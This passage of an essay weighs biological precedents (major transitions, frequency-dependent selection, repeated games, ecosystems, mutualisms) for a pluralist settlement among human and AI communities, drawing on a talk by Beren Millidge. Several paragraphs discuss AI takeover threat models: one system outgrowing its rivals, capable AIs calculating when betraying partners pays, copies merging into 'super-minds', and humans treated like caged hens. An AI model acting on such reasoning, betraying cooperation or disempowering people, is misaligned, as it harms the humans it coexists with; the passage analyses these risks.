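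Okasha holds that in a major transition the parts lose their status as organisms and the new whole acquires it. Moral importance would not pass from people to their settlement in the same way, because a person in a perfectly integrated settlement could still be lonely or in pain. A transition could therefore succeed by every biological measure and still fail morally, because those measures cover offspring and output but not how well anyone lives.

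A settlement could copy the mechanisms without the goal. Equal shares can serve communities as well as genes, and inspections need not make anyone a sterile worker. This answers much of the objection, but the designers would still have to decide whose interests the shares should serve. Suppose one community has 1 million people and another has 9 million. If the two communities get equal shares, each person in the small one gets nine times as much. If every person gets an equal share, a community can enlarge its total by growing. If AI systems count as persons too, it could grow by copying them, and the rule would reward the runaway expansion it was meant to prevent.

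Peace between communities also does not determine what happens inside them. Tomasik warns in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that an end to Darwinian competition would not necessarily end suffering. People might run vast simulations of wild nature or create minds that learn through pain. He is nonetheless more hopeful about a future without such competition. But a settlement that left each community entirely free within its borders would have to tolerate cruelty there. Forbidding cruelty would require inspecting far more than weapons and growth.

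### Whether competition needs suppressing

The argument from biology depends on the premise that unchecked competition would destroy what communities value. The AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned this premise in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. He considered a future in which perhaps trillions of AI systems compete and none takes over, and in which many people fear that only values that help an AI gain resources would survive. Millidge pointed out that intense competition has not made nature uniform. Plankton compete for light in an ocean that offers few separate niches, yet no "uber-plankton" has replaced all the others.

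Millidge's main explanation is frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a type depends on how common it is. A species does worse as it becomes common because predators and parasites adapt to it. Suppose a species multiplies by 1.3 − 0.5x each generation, where x is its share of the population, while its rivals' numbers stay constant. When it is rare, it grows by almost 30 per cent a generation. At a share of 60 per cent it has no advantage, and at 80 per cent it shrinks by a tenth. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker parties form a coalition against anyone who threatens to take over.

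A large enough advantage overcomes the effect. If the species multiplied by 1.6 − 0.5x, it would still be growing by about 10 per cent when it made up nearly the whole population, so it would replace every rival. Frequency dependence may also not be what keeps plankton diverse. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who drew attention to the puzzle in 1961, suggested that conditions in the water change before any species has time to displace the others.

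Millidge makes a similar case for values. Cooperative groups tend to beat individuals who fight one another, so competition can favour affection, which supports cooperation, and anger, which leads people to punish those who exploit others' cooperation. He also sees liberalism as a product of competition, because it let people with different beliefs work together, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. AI systems that had to live together might develop similar values for the same reasons.

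He doesn't claim that this happens everywhere. In his account, it depends on several conditions:

- The parties have roughly equal power, so a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain more by working together than by fighting.
- They meet repeatedly, remember what others did and care about their reputations.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
- Cheating is possible, so they need values that discourage it.
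- They cannot calculate exactly when cheating would pay, so they follow general rules such as not stealing.

A standard model of repeated dealings shows why the third condition matters. Two parties each gain 3 units when both cooperate and 1 when neither does. A party that betrays a cooperator gains 5. After each round, another follows with probability d, and a betrayal ends cooperation for good. Continued cooperation yields 3/(1 − d) on average, and betrayal yields 5 + d/(1 − d), so cooperation yields at least as much when d is 0.5 or more. But a community that could conquer its rival in one attack would not have to face it again, so the prospect of future rounds would not restrain it.

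Millidge doubts whether AI will meet his conditions. One system may become far more powerful than the rest, although he notes that a system stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all of them together. AI systems with one fixed goal each would have less to trade than people, who want many things. Very capable systems might work out the best moment to betray a partner instead of following a rule against betrayal. If AI systems could read one another's thoughts, cheating might disappear, and so might many of the values that exist to prevent it.

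Systems that can merge may not remain separate parties. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh could not be sure his generals and tax collectors would stay loyal. An AI could send copies of itself instead. Millidge thinks this could produce "super-minds" made of many smaller minds, much as cells formed bodies, and that everything might eventually join one of them. Some parts of a super-mind could begin to reproduce for themselves, as cancer cells do. A super-mind might also be temporary, like a slime mould whose cells come together and later disperse.

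Competition can favour cooperation that excludes some parties. People cooperate closely with one another and still keep billions of hens in cages, because hens cannot join a coalition or retaliate. People could be in the hens' position among much more capable AI systems. Keeping power roughly equal might also require limits on growth, so Millidge's argument better supports a settlement with a few narrow rules than one with no rules.

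### Ecosystems and mutualisms as precedents

If competition can sustain diversity, an ecosystem may be a better precedent for a pluralist settlement than a body. A rainforest contains thousands of species that reproduce separately and live in different ways. Unlike the parts of a body, they did not have to give up their independence, and no central authority keeps them in balance.

A forest can remain diverse while its species die out, if new ones replace them. The great majority of species that have ever lived are extinct. A settlement is meant to protect particular communities and the people in them, so it would fail if they disappeared, even if equally varied communities took their place.

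Ecosystems are also vulnerable to newcomers. Wilson and Hessen (2014), in *Blueprint for the Global Village*, observe that a single species can ravage an entire ecosystem while benefiting only itself. The brown tree snake, which reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. The birds had evolved without such a predator and had no time to adapt. A community with a sudden lead in AI could be as unfamiliar to its neighbours as the snake was to the birds, and it would spread faster. Carlsmith's "locusts" would be newcomers of this kind.

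Mutualisms, in which different species benefit one another, are closer to what a settlement needs. The partners can keep their own ways of life and restrain each other without a shared ancestor or a ruler. But each partner is safe only while the other needs it. Tang's comparison with mitochondria has the same weakness.

A mutualism may also lead to the loss of independence that a settlement is supposed to prevent. Lean and Jones argue that separate lineages can fuse through stages of growing interdependence, as happened with complex cells, lichens and corals. Communities that traded more and more with one another could likewise merge without ever deciding to. But fusion is not inevitable. Figs and the wasps that pollinate them have remained separate species for more than 60 million years, although neither can now reproduce without the other.
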